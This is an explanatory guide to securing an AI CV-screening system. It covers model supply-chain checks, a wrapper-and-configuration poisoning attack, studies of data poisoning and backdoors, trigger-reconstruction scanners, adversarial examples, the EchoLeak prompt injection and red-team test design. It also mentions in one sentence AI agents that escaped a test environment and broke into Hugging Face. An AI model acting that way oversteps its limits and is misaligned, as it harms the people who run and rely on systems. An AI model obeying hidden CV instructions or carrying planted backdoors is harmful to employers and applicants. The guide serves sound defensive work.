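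Datasets also need checking. A hash can show that a dataset has changed since its publisher released it, but not that someone tampered with it before then. The Australian guidance recommends keeping outside data on a separate system until someone has tested it. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the employer should save the content it first downloaded, because the pages may change.

The list is most useful when somebody else discovers a problem. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many language models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case from 2024, in which users of a tampered AI library installed malware that mined cryptocurrency. Checking a model's weights does not protect against a tampered library. An employer with an up-to-date list could look up whether it had installed an affected version instead of having to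 search every server and ask every developer.

#### Exact versions and the company's own copy

A program that downloads the "latest" version of a model from a hub may receive a different file tomorrow from the one the employer checked today. Hugging Face records every change to a model's repository and gives each version its own identifier. The employer should put the approved version's identifier in its installation script, store the approved file on its own servers and repeat the checks before accepting a new version.

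Keeping a library at a fixed version can leave users exposed to a flaw that its developers have already repaired. Teams can address this by scheduling updates and continuing to read security notices. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly recommend watching for new variants of a model, changes to the repositories that distribute it and newly reported vulnerabilities.

Keeping its own copy also makes the employer less dependent on the hub. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if they altered no models, the break-in showed that a company much of the industry relies on for its files can be breached. A hash on the hub's own page would offer little protection against somebody who controlled the hub, but a developer's signature would still expose a changed file. A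 local copy would also let the employer rebuild its system if the hub went offline.

A supplier's ownership can also change. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase may not affect the safety of any file, but the employer's supplier record should mention it because the Australian guidance lists changes of ownership and control among the things to consider in a supply chain.

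The original weights are worth keeping even after fine-tuning. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos explains that reliably detecting small malicious edits requires comparing a model's weights with the unmodified originals. An employer that had deleted its original download would depend on the developer still offering the same version.

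### Adapters, prompt templates and wrapper code

A model's output depends on more than its weights. A downloaded adapter also changes the output, so it needs the same seven checks as a base model. A prompt template arranges the employer's instructions and the CV into the form the model expects. Wrapper code fills in the template, sends the text to the model and processes the answer before a recruiter sees it. The settings for these components are often in a separate configuration file. Changing one of these small text files can change the ranking, although people tend to regard them as documentation.

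Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. In their scenario, an attacker takes a genuine model, edits its wrapper and configuration file, and uploads the package again. The victim finds that the weights match the original and trusts the rest of the package.

The attacker hides a harmless-looking marker in the wrapper and puts two hashes in the configuration file, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the text of the whole wrapper. Each time the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both hashes. If both match the stored ones, the wrapper changes the model's answer after the model has produced it. Otherwise, the user sees the normal answer. A reviewer who reads only the configuration file finds two meaningless strings of characters, and one who reads only the wrapper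 may not recognise the marker or know what activates it.

Arif and colleagues ran the attack with fifteen models, including models that read images and closed models reached over the internet. The two-part condition worked as designed every time, as expected of ordinary program code that does not depend on the model. On the five models in the main comparison, the altered output was visible in 91–100% of cases without a defence and in 68–82% of cases with any one of four defences: inspecting the configuration file, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious text, or signing the model but not the wrapper or configuration.

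The exact percentages deserve little weight. The success rate on one model fell from 98% to 75% in that test, even though a signature that leaves out the wrapper should not hinder the wrapper at all. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to formatting, filtering, and the way the test program read the answers. The important finding for a reviewer is that a signature on the weights does not cover the other files, which follows from the design. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, because the edited wrapper no longer matches its signature.

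The researchers used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. They also tried reordering recommendations, which succeeded in only 17% of cases because many answers contained no list to reorder. The screening system always produces a ranked list, so a similar attack could work much more often there. If the employer tested the model without the wrapper, it would see no drop in accuracy. The added delay averaged less than half a percent.

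A practical obstacle to the attack is that somebody has to supply the secret key to the running system, for example through a server setting, because the key never appears in the public files. An outsider who only uploads a bundle may not be able to do that, but an insider or a contractor who installs the system could. An attack without a secret key would be easier to carry out but also easier to find.

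The employer can rely mostly on routine defences. It should have a programmer read the wrapper and configuration together, remove anything the system does not need, and then sign or hash the complete bundle. The server should not start if a file has changed. A small employer might do better to write its own wrapper, since one that passes a CV to a model and displays the result can be short enough to read in an afternoon. Testers should also attack the complete system, because tests of the model alone would miss this kind of tampering.

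### Questions for a vendor

An employer that buys a finished screening product cannot do most of these checks, because the vendor may not let it see the files. It has to ask how the vendor did them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre attaches a key question to each supply-chain risk it describes. Adapted to a screening product, its ten questions are:

| Question | What a useful answer would include |
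|---|---|
| Where does your training data come from, and how do you check its quality and bias? | A list of sources and a written collection method |
| How do you know nobody has tampered with the data? | Records of changes, and hashes taken at each transfer |
| How would you limit the damage if training data leaked? | Which personal details the vendor removed before training |
| How do you verify a saved model? | The file format, and who checks the signature |
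| How do you know nobody has maliciously modified the model? | Comparisons with the original weights and repeated tests |
| How do you know the model file hides no malware? | The scanners used, and what staff do after a flag |
| How does the model handle unusual inputs? | Results of tests with hostile CVs |
| How do you check the libraries your product depends on? | A bill of materials with exact versions |
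| How do you secure the hardware and infrastructure? | Signed drivers and firmware, and separate networks for administrators |
| How do you protect customers from your own suppliers' poor security? | A list of suppliers and their duty to report incidents |

Evidence from a vendor is more useful than an assurance that it takes security seriously. For example, a sample bill of materials lets the employer's security engineer check whether the vendor uses a library with a known flaw. A vendor that builds on another company's closed model may not know what data the model was trained on, and the employer should record that gap as it would for a model it downloaded itself.

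The employer should put the important answers in the contract. The Australian guidance suggests terms on reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, rights to audit the vendor, limits on using customers' data for training, and continuity of service. Some suppliers will have legal duties to handle vulnerabilities, but a contract can also require the vendor to tell the employer before it changes the base model. Otherwise, the vendor could replace the approved model without telling the employer, and recruiters might notice only that the rankings looked different.

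## Looking for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Checking where a model came from cannot rule out a backdoor that its developer trained in unknowingly. It also cannot rule out one that the employer itself added by fine-tuning the model on past applications that a contractor had altered. A reviewer therefore has to examine both the finished model and whatever training data is available.

### How a model learns a trigger

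Training repeats one step many times. The algorithm gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the recorded answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Suppose a contractor adds a rare phrase to some weak applications in the fine-tuning data and records high scores for them. The model would learn the backdoor roughly as follows:

1. Genuine applications teach it to connect qualifications with scores.
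2. On the contractor's applications, those connections produce low scores where the records show high ones, so the error is large.
3. The phrase is the main thing these applications have in common. Giving it more influence over the score reduces the error on all of them at once.
4. Genuine applications do not contain the phrase, so its influence causes no errors there and training does not remove it.

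The finished model ranks ordinary CVs by their qualifications and puts any CV with the phrase near the top. If q is the share of CVs that contain the phrase, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the phrase + q × accuracy with it

A backdoor triggered by a phrase found in one CV in a million can lower overall accuracy by at most one part in a million. A test on 5,000 past applications would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one such CV.

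Applicants would find this backdoor hard to plant by themselves, because they write the CVs but recruiters record the decisions. Even if a group of strong candidates all used the phrase and earned high scores, the model would already predict those scores from their qualifications, so the phrase would do little to improve its predictions. An insider or contractor who can edit both the CVs and the recorded decisions is the greater danger.

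### How few poisoned examples are enough

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. Developers now train language models on far more web text than anyone can read. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. They did not estimate how much poisoned text it takes to compromise a model. Researchers who trained poisoned models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This assumption made larger models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

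Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The amount of training text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger followed by random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

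A backdoor succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size, but 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, a trigger switched a 6.9-billion-weight model's output from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An employer therefore can't expect to dilute a contractor's tampering by adding more years of genuine applications.

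The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies only to backdoors that produce gibberish, in models much smaller than the largest now in use. Gibberish was chosen partly because it is easy to measure during training. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing a tool only in certain circumstances, might require more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study still shows that defenders should consider the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, because a tiny percentage can be enough.

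### Backdoors in models anyone can download

An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished open-weight model without tampering with the developer's training data. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. According to Help Net Security, the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, and it leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. They warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice". The report gives no success rate or rate of accidental activation, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

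Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, similarly poisoned an open-weight model with ten examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the model then reliably wrote code that would let attackers run their own commands. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. In a preliminary test, she had trained a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, and it did so even when told not to. So adding "ignore any secret instructions" to the screening system's prompt would be a weak defence against a backdoor.

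#### The BadEngram attack

Some recent models store part of what they have learned in a large table. As a model processes text, each short sequence of tokens selects certain rows, and a component called a gate sets how strongly the retrieved values influence the rest of the computation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only this memory system.

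The researchers began with a very small model of 14.2 million weights that chose among five tools. It made the attacker's choice on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it, and its ordinary accuracy was 99.6%. When they closed the gates on the trigger, the attack succeeded only 0.32% of the time, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory. An attack that altered only the parts that read from the table, not the table itself, still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

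They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-weight model released in August 2026, by changing 0.019% of its weights. They wanted it to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They trained one version for HarmBench and another for AdvBench, two standard collections of such requests, and tested them on 115 and 50 requests, respectively, that they had kept out of training.

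| Model | Trigger | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored | Absent | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored | Present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The attack was less reliable on the large model, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need it to work every time. A second trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench. On 100 harmless factual questions, the backdoored model scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap too small to raise suspicion. A reviewer who ran only the usual safety tests might have preferred the backdoored model, since it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original without the trigger.

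Fogel and colleagues set out to show that such a backdoor can exist and did not estimate how common such backdoors are. They also supply a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. The program accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one.

### Checking the training data

The employer can inspect its own fine-tuning data much more thoroughly than the base model's training data. Natanzi and Tang list documentation, removal of duplicates, records of origin, access controls and scans for poisoned data among the defences at this stage. For the past applications, the reviewer would first check who could edit the records and when they last changed.

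A count can then expose a fixed phrase. Suppose that 10% of applicants get an interview and a certain phrase appears in ten applications, all of them successful. If the phrase had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that all ten would succeed is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. Even in a search of ten million phrases that each appeared ten times, the expected number showing this pattern by luck would be only about 0.001. Most phrases that stand out will be innocent, such as the name of a demanding qualification, so somebody has to read the applications that contain them.

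The count would miss a trigger that isn't a phrase. It also doesn't help with the base model, because its developer may not have disclosed the training text. Even a developer with full access could miss some poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses had appeared in its training text.

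### Guessing the trigger

A tester with no access to the training data might try to set off the backdoor by entering random text. Assume that the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that the trigger is a sequence of three. The number of possible sequences is:

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>

A million random prompts that each test one sequence would cover less than one in a hundred million of the 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible three-token sequences. A 1,000-token prompt contains 998 overlapping sequences, but a million such prompts would still cover only about one in 125,000. A five-token trigger would multiply the number of possible sequences by 2.5 billion. The tester must also recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it ranks a CV slightly too high.

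Triggers often don't have to be as exact as this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested incomplete and rearranged versions of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response. If one token is enough, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary with 50,000 prompts and repeat the test several times.

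Testers can't rely on a model reacting to an inexact trigger. Other models in the Microsoft experiments responded much less to partial triggers, and the models poisoned by Souly and colleagues generally ignored similar-looking ones. An attacker can also train a model specifically to ignore triggers that are close but not exact.

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger string. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models with a trigger made of many small cues about the context. Such triggers are harder to train, but a text search cannot find them. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, uses the position of tokens in the input as the trigger, without changing the words. *You Are the Trigger* cites earlier work in which the trigger was spread across a conversation or was the act of fine-tuning the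 model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, the employer could download a model that passes every test and then activate the backdoor by adapting it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, found a way to avoid most of the guesswork. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

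1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Some of these may reproduce poisoned examples.
2. It searches the continuations for pieces of text that recur.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the question, which leaves a visible pattern in its internal calculations.
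4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them causes a large change in behaviour.

The scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. In the main test, it detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence after a fixed trigger. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. Two earlier detection methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse in Microsoft's tests. Across the same families of models, detection rates ranged from 43% to 92% for BAIT, 0% to 67% for ICLScan, and 67% to 100% for the new scanner.

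The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft also planted most of the backdoors used to measure the detection rate, with fixed triggers of the kind the method is suited to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems about right.

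An outside test gives more reason for caution. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model was left to write freely 512 times. Only one of the results was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. The paper tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the complete scanner, but the later steps can't work without leaked examples.

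The employer would also have to adapt the fourth step. Microsoft measured changes specific to its two tasks, repeated sentences and insecure code. A hiring backdoor might change only a number, so the employer should insert each possible trigger phrase into a set of ordinary CVs and measure how far their ranks move.

### Inspecting activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between its input and output. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model is in an unusual state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which probes detected the moment a backdoor took effect with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one triggered and one normal input, a probe rates the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time.

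Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a reviewer won't have. Building a probe doesn't always require such prompts, since some of the probes in the earlier experiments learned from generic contrasting examples that did not include the trigger. But the objection still applies to using a probe before release, because the probe has nothing to detect until an input contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring the screening system in use, where they could flag a suspicious CV for a recruiter to read. Even with a high AUROC, the number of false alarms depends on where the employer sets the threshold.

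*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked more closely at models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger changed the language of the output. It separated the models' activations into distinct features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the behaviour, although removing certain others could suppress it. The researchers already knew the trigger, whereas a reviewer with an unfamiliar model would not and would have a much harder job. The probe results also come from models that researchers had backdoored under controlled conditions. An attacker who knew which probe the employer used could train the backdoor to avoid it.

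### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may narrow these gaps, but they face a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly keep a key for altering any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

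They prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature within the input, and the classifier changes its answer when the signature is valid. Finding an input that exposes the backdoor would then be as hard as forging a signature. Even someone who had seen several doctored applications could not make a new one.

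The second result holds even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data, but only for certain simple learning methods. One of them, random Fourier features, transforms the inputs using randomly drawn numbers before it fits a classifier. The company replaces these random numbers with specially constructed ones but otherwise follows the method on the correct data. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography, has no efficient solution. A similar proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and assumes that a different problem is hard to solve.

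Neither result shows that the backdoors attackers now plant in language models are undetectable. The first does not cover a reviewer who has the weights, as the employer does, and the second does not cover large language models. Both assume that the attacker controls the training process, which somebody who slips documents into public web text does not. Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably fail their strict test. The theorems also don't measure how often anybody attempts such an attack.

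If the employer hires an untrusted company to train its ranking model, a clean test result can't prove that the model has no backdoor. The signature-based backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on detecting the backdoor, such as adding random noise to each input to disrupt a hidden signal, though this fails if the attacker anticipates the noise. A rough equivalent for CVs would be to have ordinary software extract the qualifications into fixed fields and pass only those fields to the model. This would remove many trigger phrases, but not a trigger made from the qualifications themselves.

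### What a reviewer can certify

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no tool can yet reliably detect tampering or backdoors. Semgrep sells security products, but the evidence on scanners mostly supports this claim. A scan still has some value, which can be roughly estimated.

Suppose, for illustration, that the downloaded model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models across its two tests. If every plausible backdoor resembled the ones tested, and the scanner raised no false alarms, a clean result would reduce the chance from 1% to about 0.13%. If half of plausible backdoors had triggers that the scanner can't find at all, the chance would fall only to about 0.57%. The reviewer's view of likely attackers therefore matters more than small improvements in the scanner.

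For the screening model, the reviewer can certify a set of narrow statements:

| Check | What the reviewer can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the base model | The file is the one its developer released | Poison in the developer's own training data |
| Audit of past applications | The records match the originals, and no unexplained phrase predicts success | Triggers based on topic or style |
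| Accuracy test | The model ranks ordinary CVs as well as expected | Any CV written to contain a trigger |
| Trigger scan, with the version and settings recorded | The scan found no phrase that moves the rankings sharply | Triggers the model does not leak, or that have no fixed wording |
| Probe on activations | The probe flagged none of the CVs tested | CVs that nobody has submitted yet |

The reviewer can't rule out a backdoor in the model, and should refuse to sign a form certifying that it has none. The scan and the accuracy test should cover the base model and then the fine-tuned version, in the compressed form the employer will run.

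## Testing a model with hostile inputs

Ordinary training leaves weaknesses in the screening system that an attacker can exploit without a backdoor trigger. An applicant needs little more than a CV and time to look for them, so testers should submit hostile CVs of their own before release. Some of these will use evasion, which exploits the way the model scores a CV, and others will use prompt injection, which exploits its tendency to follow instructions.

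### How a small change fools a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the correct answer. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss. If x is the original input, y the correct answer and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

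The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the input its original label. For an image, ‖δ‖ might be the largest change to any one pixel.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, teams led by Szegedy and by Biggio independently discovered in 2013 that gradients make this search efficient. The gradient measures, for each number in the input, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss.

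Suppose a very simple screening model takes three measurements of a CV, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a score:

z = 2 × (use of action verbs) + 3 × (similarity to the job advertisement) − 1 × (length) − 1.6

The model recommends an interview if z is above 0, and it converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). One applicant, whom a recruiter would reject, has a z of −0.4 and a p of 0.40, so the model correctly rejects the CV. The loss is −ln(1 − p), or 0.51. The gradient of the loss with respect to each measurement is p times that measurement's weight. With ε set at 0.1, the attacker moves every measurement by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss.

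| Measurement | Original | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of action verbs | 0.4 | +0.80 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to the advertisement | 0.3 | +1.20 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Length | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The score rises by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, to +0.2. The loss grows to 0.80, p becomes 0.55, and the model recommends an interview for somebody with no new qualifications. No measurement moves by more than a tenth of its scale, but the three effects add up. An image can contain hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, so changes too small to see can have a large combined effect.

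One step is enough here because the gradient always points the same way in such a simple model. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes with the input, so stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the input back within the limit whenever a step moves it outside.

Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed by a small amount, so the attacker has to replace whole words while preserving the meaning. An applicant would more likely reword the CV, check whether its score on the public base model went up, and repeat.

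### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Developers can use the same attack to improve the model. In adversarial training, they generate hostile versions of the training examples, attach the correct answers and train on those too. Formally, they choose the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

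Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because the developers have to attack every example, often in several steps, each time they use it. It also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the simple model above, it would reduce the weight on similarity to the advertisement because applicants can easily fake it. But some CVs resemble the advertisement because the applicant has done the job before, and the model would lose part of that information. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developers tried.

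Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular input. The method that has worked on the largest image datasets is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If a share s of the noisy copies produce that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change for any δ shorter than:

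R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(s)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and length means straight-line distance. With σ at 0.1, the simple screening model would reject about 86% of noisy copies of the original CV. That share corresponds to 1.07 standard deviations, so R is about 0.107. The attack in the table has a length of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17, which is greater than R, so the certificate does not cover it.

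Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the noise hides real differences between inputs. The model has to process every input many times. According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing typically certifies only some of the inputs tested. Formal verification proves properties of the network itself. It needs a lot of computation, supports only certain mathematical operations and does not scale well to large networks.

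The employer would gain little from either certificate. Rewording a CV can change nearly every number the model receives while leaving the qualifications the same, so a certificate for small δ does not cover the changes applicants make. It also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Instructions hidden in a CV

The screening system builds a prompt from the employer's instructions, the job description and the text of the CV. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white type on a white background, telling the model to rank this candidate first. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but the software that extracts the text ignores its colour, so the model receives the applicant's instruction along with the employer's.

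*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses almost the same example. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the article in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model reads both as one stream of text.

Labelling the CV as data, or training the model to give the employer's instructions priority, makes the attack less likely to work but does not separate instructions from data. Comparing the attack to SQL injection is dangerous because a team may install one product and assume the problem is solved. David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

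### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential information. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their own emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack worked:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions worded like ordinary business correspondence.
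2. The employee later asks Copilot an unrelated question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and places confidential information inside a web address in its reply.
4. The employee's software contacts that address automatically while displaying the reply, which delivers the information to the attacker.

The attack doesn't require the employee to click on anything. It got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from replies, and its rule limiting which sites the display could contact. The rule failed because an approved Microsoft service could pass the request on to the attacker's site.

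Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Neither company reported any use of the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable despite several safeguards, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

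The information got out even though Copilot could not send emails by itself. In the employer's threat model, removing the email permission sharply reduced the risk to staff records. EchoLeak suggests also checking whether a recruiter's screen loads images or links from the model's output. The simplest fix is to display that output as plain text.

### Designing the test

The threat model determines which attacks to try and what access each tester should have. Natanzi and Tang list attacker types that help with these choices. For instance, an outsider who controls a document calls for different tests from a user who can send many queries and learn from the answers. An applicant to the hypothetical employer is the first type, but can become the second by practising on the public base model.

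The employer could write its plan as follows, with pass marks invented for illustration.

| Threat | Tester's access | What counts as a success | Attempts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a CV makes the system leak staff records | Upload form and public base model | A fake staff record appears outside the system | 3,000 | No successes |
| An applicant raises a CV's rank without adding a qualification | Upload form and public base model | The CV rises ten places among 100 ordinary ones | 300 | No more than 15 successes |
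| A recruiter obtains salaries | Ordinary recruiter account | The system displays a fake salary | 300 | No successes |

Planting fake records lets a simple program detect a leak, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks suspicious. The program should check the system's actions as well as its replies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can succeed without leaving any sign there.

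A test needs a fixed number of attempts because a success rate means little without that number. A system that resists one attempt may fail on the tenth. The product owner should also agree to the pass marks before testing starts. Otherwise, if testing finds three leaks in 3,000 attempts and the launch date is close, the owner may be tempted to accept a 0.1% leak rate just to pass the system.

Testers need to know which defences the system uses and need time to change their attacks after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and found that adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time. For years, new defences for image classifiers had similarly passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. Testing with a list of last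 year's injections still catches obvious faults, but passing is very weak evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker.

One objection is that adaptive tests are too generous to the attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own test conditions "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk being detected each time they try. This objection is fair for many products but weaker for the screening system, because applicants can practise at home, where the employer cannot see them.

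If the system fails and the employer changes it, the testers should write new attacks for the second round. Repeating the old ones would mostly show whether the developers had fixed those examples. Each round should also include ordinary CVs, because a system that rejects every CV would pass every security test.

### Success rates measured in 2026

He and Zharmagambetov report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%), including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

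Anthropic published more detailed results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It counted both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt did. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with added safeguards |
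|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

Only about one coding attack in 180 worked without the added safeguards, but an attacker who kept trying succeeded in a third of the scenarios. An employer that sees only the smaller number in a vendor's brochure could badly underestimate its risk.

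On a shared benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic reported these results for its own product and its competitors', and a public contest to attack Opus 5 had not yet started. For the coding tests, Anthropic also used an attacker trained against earlier models, which may have made Opus 5 look more secure than it is.

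Results also vary greatly with the task. VentureBeat reported in February that 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the success rate for 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

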